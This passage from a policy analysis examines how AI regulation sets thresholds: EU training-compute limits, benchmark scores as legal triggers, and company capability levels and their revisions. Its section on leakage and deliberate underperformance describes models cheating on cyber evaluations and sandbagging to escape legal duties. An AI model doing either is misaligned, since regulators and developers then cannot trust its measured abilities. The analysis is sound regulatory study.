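If the threshold should instead catch every model as able as those just above the line in 2023, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Estimates of efficiency at the frontier are very uncertain, because testing it there is prohibitively expensive. Assume that developers need a third as many operations each year for the same ability. After three years the threshold would be

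10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23

| End of year | Keeps its position relative to the largest runs | Keeps catching the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2024 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2025 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

The two thresholds now differ by a factor of about 2,500. Different growth rates would change the size of the gap, but one threshold would still rise and the other fall. If efficiency only doubled each year, the lower threshold would be 1.25 × 10^24, an eighth of the present 10^25. A threshold fixed at 10^25 serves neither aim well, because it covers older, weaker models that are no longer near the frontier and misses newer, smaller ones that can do what the strongest models of 2023 did.

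Lowering the threshold that far would almost erase the distinction between systemic-risk models and ordinary general-purpose ones. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level and another 126 that might have reached it. If efficiency kept tripling each year, a threshold tied to 2023 abilities would fall to 10^23 in early 2028, and the stricter duties would then apply to nearly every general-purpose model.

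The 10^23 figure also shows that the Commission can move quickly when no legal act is necessary. A working paper earlier in 2025 had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and officials raised it to 10^23 after a public consultation. The figure appears only in guidelines, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as not legally binding.

Erben and colleagues favor a threshold that tracks the frontier. They recommend raising it to 10^26 to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number they think a regulator could examine properly. If between 10 and 30 models are above 10^26 in late 2026, that threshold would still come close to their target. As abilities spread to smaller models, they would have the Commission designate the dangerous ones individually and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

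Erben and colleagues' case for raising the threshold assumes that an ability becomes less dangerous over time, because defenders gain the same tools and institutions adapt. This may be true of writing convincing spam, but it is less obviously true of helping a novice make a biological weapon, where the danger depends little on how many stronger models exist. A recital to the Act adds to the difficulty by asking for thresholds that strongly predict both a model's capabilities and its systemic risk. Erben and colleagues concede that the relationship between the two is poorly understood, and they leave the regulator to decide what the threshold should aim to do.

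### Three ways of adjusting the number

The simplest method in the study sets the threshold at a fraction of the largest known training run, such as a tenth. If the largest run took 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^26. The threshold would follow the frontier without anyone proposing a change, but developers could not be sure which duties would apply to a run they were planning. A leading company could also move the threshold by disclosing or concealing a large run, and the formula does not adjust for efficiency.

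Reviews at fixed intervals give officials time to consult and examine evidence of harm. The compute used in the largest training runs is growing 4.5-fold a year, or roughly doubling every six months, so a regulator that reviewed the threshold twice a year would have to roughly double it each time for it to last until the next review. Companies would know the dates and could time their training or disclosures accordingly. Any response to a breakthrough just after a review would also have to wait for the next one.

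Under the third method, a permanent expert body assesses the threshold continuously and can recommend a change at any time. Erben and colleagues lean towards this method, although their summary also recommends reviews twice a year. A permanent body would build expertise, but it would need staff, and its decisions could take developers by surprise. Erben and colleagues suggest that it publish non-binding projected ranges for future thresholds. Since training a large model takes two to six months, a forecast covering the next six months would give most developers enough warning.

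The Commission already has most of what the third method requires. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, monitors the technology continuously, and Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the threshold at any time. It may soon have better data as well. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that in spring 2026 the Commission was considering industry-wide forecasts of computing capacity and algorithmic efficiency. But nothing obliges the AI Office to publish a conclusion, so neither developers nor governments can tell whether it has decided to keep 10^25 or has made no decision.

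### Pressure without a decision

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 about an update.

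The Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. Bertuzzi does not report why, but the Commission may have wanted to limit negotiation. Parliament and the Council can only accept or reject a delegated act changing the number. If the number were in a bill, they could bargain over it and over every duty attached to it.

In February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for the year, which included a review of the compute threshold (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Two months later it had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

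The EU then reopened the AI Act anyway. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Official Journal of the European Union published on 24 July, changed many provisions and delayed others. The Act will now take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament updates. The amending law left the threshold in Article 51(2) at 10^25, and no delegated act appears to have changed it since.

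The threshold began to matter more on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained powers to enforce the rules. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) summarises these powers. The AI Office can demand documents, commission independent evaluations of a model and, in extreme cases, have it withdrawn from the market. Fines for refusing information or an evaluation can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Office intends to keep relying mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those fail.

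The Commission has a fair argument for waiting, because companies had prepared for duties at 10^25 and a change just before enforcement would have upset their plans. The AI Office also has little evidence yet about the models just above the threshold. If evaluations repeatedly found them harmless, an increase would be better justified than one based on the number of models or the wishes of two governments. However, the need for predictability is a reason to announce changes well in advance, which the Commission could have done in 2025.

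Workload is a reason to raise the threshold. In October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, and an understaffed office would benefit from a shorter list of models. But raising the threshold would release some models from scrutiny just as the rules began to apply, and the Commission would have to defend that to people who, like Hacker, thought the original number too high.

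The European threshold fits the test for entrenchment more closely than the American one. Officials called it an initial figure in 2023, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) still described the Act as setting it "initially". The threshold no longer singles out the most advanced models. The Commission has planned a briefing on an update and listed a review among its priorities, which comes close to admitting this, but it has not said so publicly. Legal difficulty cannot explain the delay in updating the threshold, although it could partly explain the delay over the MTOPS measure in US export law. The European delay has so far lasted little more than a year, which is short compared with the delay over Europe's old driving cycle.

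### Abilities that training compute does not measure

Raising or lowering the threshold helps only as long as training compute predicts what a model can do. Erben and colleagues think compute is still the best measure available before a model exists, but they find that it is becoming a weaker predictor. Models used to gain most new abilities in pre-training, the long first phase in which they learn to predict text. Later phases now add a good deal with much less computation. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 3.5 × 10^23 operations to teach Llama 3.1 405B to follow instructions, roughly 1 percent of the computation used in pre-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek put about 20 percent of the computation for its R1 model into later training and got a disproportionate improvement in reasoning.

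Smaller models show the same pattern on particular tasks. In one experiment, researchers used high-quality synthetic data generated by other models to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. This additional training raised its accuracy from 45 to 68 percent and used about 2 percent as much compute as its original training. Size still matters, though, because small models lack the broad reasoning of large ones.

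The computation that reasoning models use for each answer widens the gap. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 10,000-token answer from a model of Llama's size takes about 8 × 10^15 operations. A billion such answers would take 8 × 10^24, about four-fifths of the European threshold, and none of those operations would count towards it. Erben and colleagues accept this omission because the companies that use a model, rather than its developer, often decide how long it reasons.

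They would count such work when it is part of training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from it took about 10^11, so a rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99 percent of the computation.

Distillation is harder to capture. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10^26 operations and uses its outputs to train a small one with 10^24. The study's method counts the operations used to produce outputs specifically for the small model, but not those used to train the large one, so the small model's total could stay far below 10^25. New York once had a clause for such models but dropped it. Counting all of the large model's training would overstate the small model's ability, and nobody has a reliable way to work out what share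 to count.

Synthetic data raises a similar problem. A recital in the Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count towards the total, but Erben and colleagues would exclude any data that a developer could reuse for other models, partly because outsiders cannot trace how much compute went into it. One public dataset, for example, contains outputs from 17 models, many of them from companies that do not disclose their training compute. Any rule about what counts also gives developers an incentive to move work into whatever it excludes.

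They argue that training compute would become useless as an early warning if companies stopped training larger base models and instead kept improving old ones with techniques that need little compute. Models could then become more capable while their total training compute hardly changed. Lowering the threshold would not help, because it would cover many weak models without distinguishing the strong ones. They saw no sign of this shift in 2025, when companies were still building larger computing clusters.

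The Act lets the Commission individually designate capable models as posing systemic risk even if their training compute is below 10^25, but the Commission has made little progress on this. In February 2026 it gave the designation criteria lower priority in its work for the year, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). It can still designate a model under the Act's annex, but providers below the threshold have no detailed guidance on when it would.

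## Benchmarks as legal tests

Lawmakers who distrust training compute could instead attach duties to a model's score on a benchmark. Several of the main AI laws mention benchmarks, but none yet imposes a duty at a given score on a named test. If such a threshold became entrenched, it could do more harm than an outdated compute threshold, because some benchmarks stop being useful within months.

### Benchmarks in the legal texts

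The European Union has gone furthest in using benchmarks as legal tests. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, a model is classed as a systemic risk if "indicators and benchmarks", among other tools, show that it has high-impact capabilities. Exceeding the threshold of 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it has them. The Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act, and according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* these should be "strong predictors" of how general, capable and risky a model is. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designating models individually, which include "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities" in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but neither it nor Article 51 names a specific test.

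Benchmark scores already matter when a provider contests the presumption. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) told these providers to submit actual or forecast benchmark results, but let them choose the tests. Officials will compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time, and they do not regard high-impact capability as "a fixed level of capabilities". A score that put a model at the frontier in 2025 could therefore support a rebuttal in 2027.

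The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also leaves the choice to developers. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission presents the code as a way to demonstrate compliance. In the safety and security chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix requires testing methods that bring out a model's full ability and limit deception by the model.

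US government testers use a named benchmark, but no legal duty depends on the score. In July 2026, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with others on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the comparison. An early version of California's SB 1047 came closer to a legal test because it covered models that could match a 2024 model on common benchmarks, but it did not name the benchmarks.

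| Text | Role of benchmarks | Who chooses the tests |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 | Evidence of high-impact capabilities | Commission, by delegated act |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | One criterion for designating a model | Commission, case by case |
| Commission guidelines, 2025 | Evidence for a rebuttal | Provider |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | State-of-the-art evaluation | Provider |
| US federal testing, July 2026 | ExploitBench, by name, with no duty attached | Government testers |
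| Senator Warner's bill, 2026 (not law) | Tests for a described ability | A new federal board |
| California SB 53, 2025 | None in the definition of a frontier model | Developer |

New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so a test score plays no part in theirs either.

### How a suite could become fixed

A benchmark hardens into law most directly through a static reference, in which the law cites one dated edition of a test. Suppose that in 2020 a legislature had attached a duty to a score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in dozens of subjects published that year. Each question had four possible answers, and some of the answers marked as correct were wrong. Researchers later published MMLU-Pro, with ten options and better marking. A model that guesses at random scores 25 percent on MMLU and 10 percent on MMLU-Pro, so the legal threshold could not carry over unchanged. Companies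 would have to keep using the old test, errors included, until the legislature amended the law. A reference to "the latest edition" would avoid this, but then whoever maintained the test could change companies' legal duties without any official deciding to.

In Europe a benchmark suite could also become entrenched through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Article 55 of the AI Act lets providers of systemic-risk models rely on the code of practice only until such a standard appears. If the standard listed particular tests, a company could still use others, but it would lose the presumption and have to defend its choice, so most companies would probably run the listed tests. Replacing those tests would take another round of committee work and a new official citation.

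Safe harbours could have a similar effect. A safe harbour spares a company some duty or liability if it follows a stated practice, and the code already contains a small one. Signatories must normally have independent evaluators assess their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can avoid this by showing that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, partly through comparable performance on benchmarks. A company that wants the exemption has a reason to run the tests used on the older model, even if better ones now exist. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code's safety chapter may indicate the norms that will shape global expectations, so the practice could spread beyond Europe.

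Evaluators have their own reason to keep an old test suite. They measure progress by comparing new models' scores with those of earlier models, and the scores are comparable only if the models took the same tests.

### How quickly tests wear out

GPQA-diamond is the hardest part of a set of science questions, some of which take an expert more than half an hour (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). When researchers released the full set in November 2023, the best system they tried, built on GPT-4, answered about 39 percent correctly and specialists in the subject about 65 percent. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 87.7 percent on GPQA-diamond, and in November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 91.9 percent.

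The Virology Capabilities Test asks how to solve problems in laboratory work with viruses. When it was released in April 2025, o3 scored 44 percent, while virologists averaged 22 percent on questions chosen to suit their specialities. A regulator therefore could not have used the test to identify the first model to match an expert. A pass mark can become useless long before scores approach the maximum, because it stops separating the leading models once they all pass.

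Cyber tests have become too easy fastest. AISI builds ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for the next best model. AISI warned at the time that ranges without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the strongest models. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had also solved Cooling Tower, a range that imitates industrial control systems.

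AISI and the security firm SpecterOps then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the result on 1 December.

| Reported | Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
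| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The models had their cyber safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave them extra access at the start. The results may overstate what the models could do to a well-run company. The results still surprised the testers. AISI's chief executive had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

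A pass mark on Zero Energy would already treat the two Astra models alike, even though GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 in usage fees and GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. A test with several levels of difficulty can also distinguish between models for longer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that success on the easy tasks of the FrontierCyber benchmark rose from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with GPT-6 Astra. On the hard tasks it rose from 17 to 39 percent, and neither model solved any "Elite" tasks. The older model did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are rough, and a law that attached a duty to solving "hard" tasks would rely on them.

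Forecasts have not helped officials stay ahead of AI progress. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

### Leakage and deliberate underperformance

A test can also mislead before models reach the top of its scale. Leakage happens when test questions get into a model's training data, for instance because someone posted them on a website that the developer copied. The model can then repeat answers it has seen. If a model could answer 60 percent of the questions without memorisation but had memorised a fifth of them, it would score 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 percent. The extra eight points would help the company advertise the model, but they would also make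 it subject to a law that imposed duties above 65 percent. The company would then have a reason to remove the test questions from its training data. Models can also raise their scores by cheating during the test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

A legal duty triggered by a test score gives companies a motive to score low. A developer can train a model to do badly at the tested tasks, which researchers call sandbagging, or test it with poor tools and too little computing time to show its full ability. Officials would struggle to police this, because testers can nearly always try harder. AISI has found that raising the limit on computation changes how capable a model appears and how fast the frontier seems to move. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. A law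 that cites a test would also have to set a computation limit, which would itself become outdated. Some models might sandbag without their developers' knowledge. In December 2025 AISI published a study of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

### The Joint Research Centre's proposals

In October 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre announced six studies by outside experts on applying the Act to general-purpose models. The study by Hobbhahn and colleagues is a nearly complete design for a legal test. It proposes combining scores from six public benchmarks, including GPQA-diamond, into one number.

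The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores along which models differ most. A model that does well on one general benchmark tends to do well on others, so a single combination can represent general ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues calculated the weights by applying the method to the scores of more than 30 models on four of the benchmarks. A regulator would multiply each result, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, by its benchmark's weight, add up the products and subtract 5.25. The table shows this calculation for an invented model.

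| Benchmark | Weight | Model's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.70 | 1.82 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.50 | 1.64 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 1.38 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.90 | 1.78 |

The products add up to 6.62, so the model's combined score is 1.37. The regulator would set the threshold by picking a reference model on the border of the systemic-risk category. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, which put the threshold at 0.99. The rule would therefore cover the invented model.

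To save money, they would test models in stages. A model that scored below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would leave the process, and the next stage would require 40 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45 percent on MATH-level-5. Only models that passed both stages would take the remaining tests. The percentages are illustrations, but testing in stages makes deliberate underperformance easier whatever the cutoffs. If the developer of the model in the example lowered its MMLU-Pro result from 70 to 64 percent, the combined score would fall only to 1.21, still well above the threshold, but the model would escape by failing the first stage.

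Hobbhahn and colleagues foresaw attempts of this kind. They would forbid training on the test questions, look for manipulation through statistics and whistleblowers, and replace a company's result with the regulator's if the regulator got a much better one by the same method. They also expect reputation to deter companies, because customers take a low score as a sign of a poor model. That deterrent will weaken as a benchmark ages, because a low score does little harm to a company's reputation once companies stop quoting the test in their advertising.

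They call a benchmark saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its maximum, and they would exclude saturated benchmarks. But they had doubts about some of the benchmarks in their own basket.

| Benchmark | Content | Citations by July 2025 | The study's view of saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 516 | Possibly almost saturated |
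| GPQA-diamond | Hard science questions | 823 | Not saturated in February 2025 |
| MATH-level-5 | Hardest level of a mathematics set | 2,411 for the whole set | Apparently not saturated in February 2025 |
| HumanEval | Programming exercises | 5,561 | Plausibly saturated by May 2025 |

One of their criteria for choosing a benchmark is general acceptance, and they suggest more than 100 citations as a possible sign of it. Tests need time to collect citations, so this criterion favours older ones, much as early adoption favoured QWERTY. HumanEval, the most cited benchmark in the table, was also the one they thought most likely to be saturated.

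The one-point rule could also take effect too late. The study acknowledges that some of the answers marked correct in GPQA may be wrong. If so, the best models will stall several points short of 100 percent, and the benchmark will never officially be saturated. The regulator would then have to use the discretion the study gives it to lower the maximum.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend replacing saturated benchmarks and updating the threshold every six months. This would solve the problem if officials could keep to the schedule, but a delegated act can take six months by itself, counting the time that Parliament and the Council have to object. The schedule could work only if the act laid down the method and left the list of tests to a document that officials could revise faster.

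Leakage is a harder problem for this design because companies can test their own models only if all the questions are public. The study suggests that regulators could add hidden questions.

A model with modest general ability may still be dangerous in one field. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) therefore proposes a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which test for specific harms such as help with biological weapons. These tests are currently a poor basis for a fixed rule. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and notes that many such tests cover very narrow topics and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Fixed tests may also miss unforeseen dangers, so Vanschoren wants human experts to keep probing the models as well.

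Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose by measuring four broad kinds of ability, such as quantitative and logical reasoning. They would use Annotated Demand Levels, a procedure that rates how much of each ability a question demands. If such ratings prove reliable, officials could replace the questions without changing what a given score means.

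### The case for a stable suite

Policymakers sometimes need to know how fast a gap is closing, which they can measure only with comparable tests. In July 2026 AISI reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months. A government deciding whether to restrict downloadable models would want to know whether the lag had really shrunk or only appeared to because the tests had changed.

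Keeping the test stable is also fairer to companies. If a regulator changed the test between March and September, companies with equally capable models could face different duties. A company that disputes its result can rerun a public, unchanged test and show where the regulator went wrong.

Regulators can keep some of these benefits by holding back part of the questions. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, mixes public and private prompts to prevent gaming, as Vanschoren notes. A model that scores 68 percent on public questions and 60 percent on equally hard secret ones has probably seen some of the public ones. But secret questions do not stay secret indefinitely, because a regulator testing a model that runs only on its developer's computers has to send the questions there.

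Rotation limits that damage. A regulator could replace a quarter of the questions every six months and use the rest to link new scores to old ones, as exam boards do when they repeat questions between sittings. Rotation does not prevent saturation, because new questions of the same difficulty will be just as easy for the best models. It also does not prevent underperformance, since a model trained to be weak at chemistry will be weak at new chemistry questions too. Replacing cyber ranges takes much more work than replacing exam questions. Zero Energy took five months to build, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it the first time AISI tested them on it, so a regulator that relied on such ranges would need a permanent team to build new ones.

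## Capability levels in company policies and in law

A capability level describes a dangerous ability in words without specifying a test for it, so it does not become outdated as a benchmark does. The companies that build the strongest models write these levels themselves. California now requires the largest of these companies to publish their levels and act on them, and the EU's code of practice has similar provisions. The companies' wording changes far more often than any legal threshold. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has revised its policy eight times since September 2023, including five times in 2026.

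### What the levels describe

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. Two concern weapons. The lower covers AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The higher covers AI that could replace one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from to design a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19. The third threshold covers AI systems that companies trust with enough access to carry out disastrous sabotage. The fourth covers AI that automates research, especially research on AI itself.

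OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have levels for weapons and for AI research. The table gives OpenAI's levels from its April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's from its September 2025 framework.

| Company | A biological level | An AI-research level | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic training in making weapons | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Weapons: filters on answers, access controls, protection against theft. Research: much stronger security, complete logs of AI development |
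| OpenAI | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known weapons | High: as useful as giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | High: safeguards before release. Critical, the next level up: safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Models could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Security measures and a written safety case before release |

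OpenAI uses "counterfactual" to mean compared with what the same novice could do with the tools of 2021. Its *Preparedness Framework* also tracks cybersecurity. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a new model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. The UK's AI Security Institute later found that its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra supported the Critical rating. Google DeepMind is further from its AI-research levels. Its model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

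These descriptions need a good deal of interpretation. Two careful testers could disagree about whether help is "significant", but they would soon agree on whether a training run used more than 10^26 operations.

### AI Safety Levels and their biological model

US health agencies have sorted laboratories into four biosafety levels since the 1980s, and each level lists the practices and equipment a laboratory needs. Teaching laboratories that grow harmless bacteria work at level 1, and laboratories that handle Ebola work at level 4. In September 2023, Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on this system and put its models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously, and ASL-4 was left to be defined later. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised to pause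 if a model was about to reach a level before the matching safeguards were ready.

Biologists classify microbes by risk group and, on a separate scale, laboratories by biosafety level. Anthropic at first used "ASL" for both the model and its safeguards. In October 2024 it limited the term to safeguards and began to describe dangerous abilities separately as "capability thresholds", which brought its scheme closer to the biological one.

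A deeper weakness of the analogy is that AI developers have to specify safeguards for models that nobody has built. A microbiologist usually knows what a pathogen does before deciding where to handle it, and the same pathogen will need much the same laboratory next year. By 2026 Anthropic had concluded that listing the controls for future levels in advance was "overly rigid". It still uses ASLs to describe the protections on existing models, but for future abilities it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, without specifying how.

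### Three years of revisions

The table lists the main changes to the levels and how close the companies' models were at the time.

| Date | Change | Where the models stood |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first levels | Below ASL-3 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes four categories, each with four levels | Well below the upper levels |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its first levels | Below all of them |
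| October 2024 | Anthropic adds an AI-research threshold and stops treating self-replication as a trigger | Below ASL-3 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and splits the AI-research threshold in two | Seven weeks before it adopted ASL-3 protections |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops its low and medium levels and the persuasion category | Close to High in biology |
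| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Eight days before it adopted ASL-3 protections |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind rewords its biological level and adds one for harmful manipulation | A model had just set off its biological early warning |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the general promise to pause | Two weeks after it called the AI-research threshold hard to rule out |
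| April to July 2026 | Anthropic rewords the AI-research threshold twice and the new-weapons threshold once | Close to the AI-research threshold |

Anthropic based its 2024 revision on a year's experience with the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short of its own rules. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests lacked a promised safety margin. The margin was meant to give a warning while a model still had only a sixth of the effective computation it would need to become dangerous. Nobody knew how to measure this reliably, so Anthropic removed the margin. It also lengthened the interval between tests to six months and stopped treating the ability to survive and spread without human help as a trigger for ASL-3, because it no longer thought this ability, at the level it had described, required such strong protection.

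OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework was the first since 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Removing the low and medium levels made little practical difference, because OpenAI could already release a model rated medium. Removing the persuasion category mattered more, because GPT-4o had scored highest in that category in 2024, at the edge of medium. OpenAI moved persuasion to its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying. No model lost a safeguard through this change, but a more persuasive model will no longer trigger safeguards under the framework.

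The timing of Anthropic's May 2025 change is harder to defend. ASL-3 security already did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new wording extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned, plausibly, that a biological attack was more likely to result from many users bypassing the model's refusals than from one employee stealing the model. But on 22 May, eight days after the revision made the standard easier to meet, Anthropic adopted ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold.

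Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite went furthest. Two weeks earlier, the company had written that it relied on more subjective judgement than it liked to confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the AI-research threshold. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not unconditionally commit Anthropic to the industry-wide part. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others did not, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises to delay only in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its leading competitors can show that their own safeguards are strong.

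Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a lesson from more than two years of using the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee writing in a personal capacity points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always said that competitors' behaviour might lead it to do so. The employee also accepts that people could easily have come to see the policy as binding.

### What "double the rate" means

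Anthropic's AI-research threshold needed the most rewording. In February 2026 Anthropic described AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This could mean that AI models improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning, and the policy now gives an example. If a company normally triples both the computation it uses and the efficiency of its training methods each year, it makes a ninefold yearly gain. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably achieve less, because a team that writes its experiments twice as fast may still have to wait for chips.

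The July revision also covers the case in which AI only keeps progress from slowing. If progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold, AI would have doubled the rate, since a ninefold gain equals two threefold gains in succession. Yet the company would be moving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and a constant pace gives little reason to expect one. The pace must be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest that it has sustained without it, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues.

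The reasoning is sound, but the revision excluded one way of crossing the threshold when Anthropic was close to it. An outside evaluator later thought that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the revision took effect.

### The dispute with METR and the November statement

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has twice reviewed what Anthropic publishes about automated research. METR (2026) examined the first risk report, from February, and issued an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text. For the review of the second report, from August, Anthropic gave METR the private version and a large amount of internal data.

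The public version of the August report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet" a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's own example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of the 81-fold gain from a factor of two, a difference far smaller than the measurement error. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

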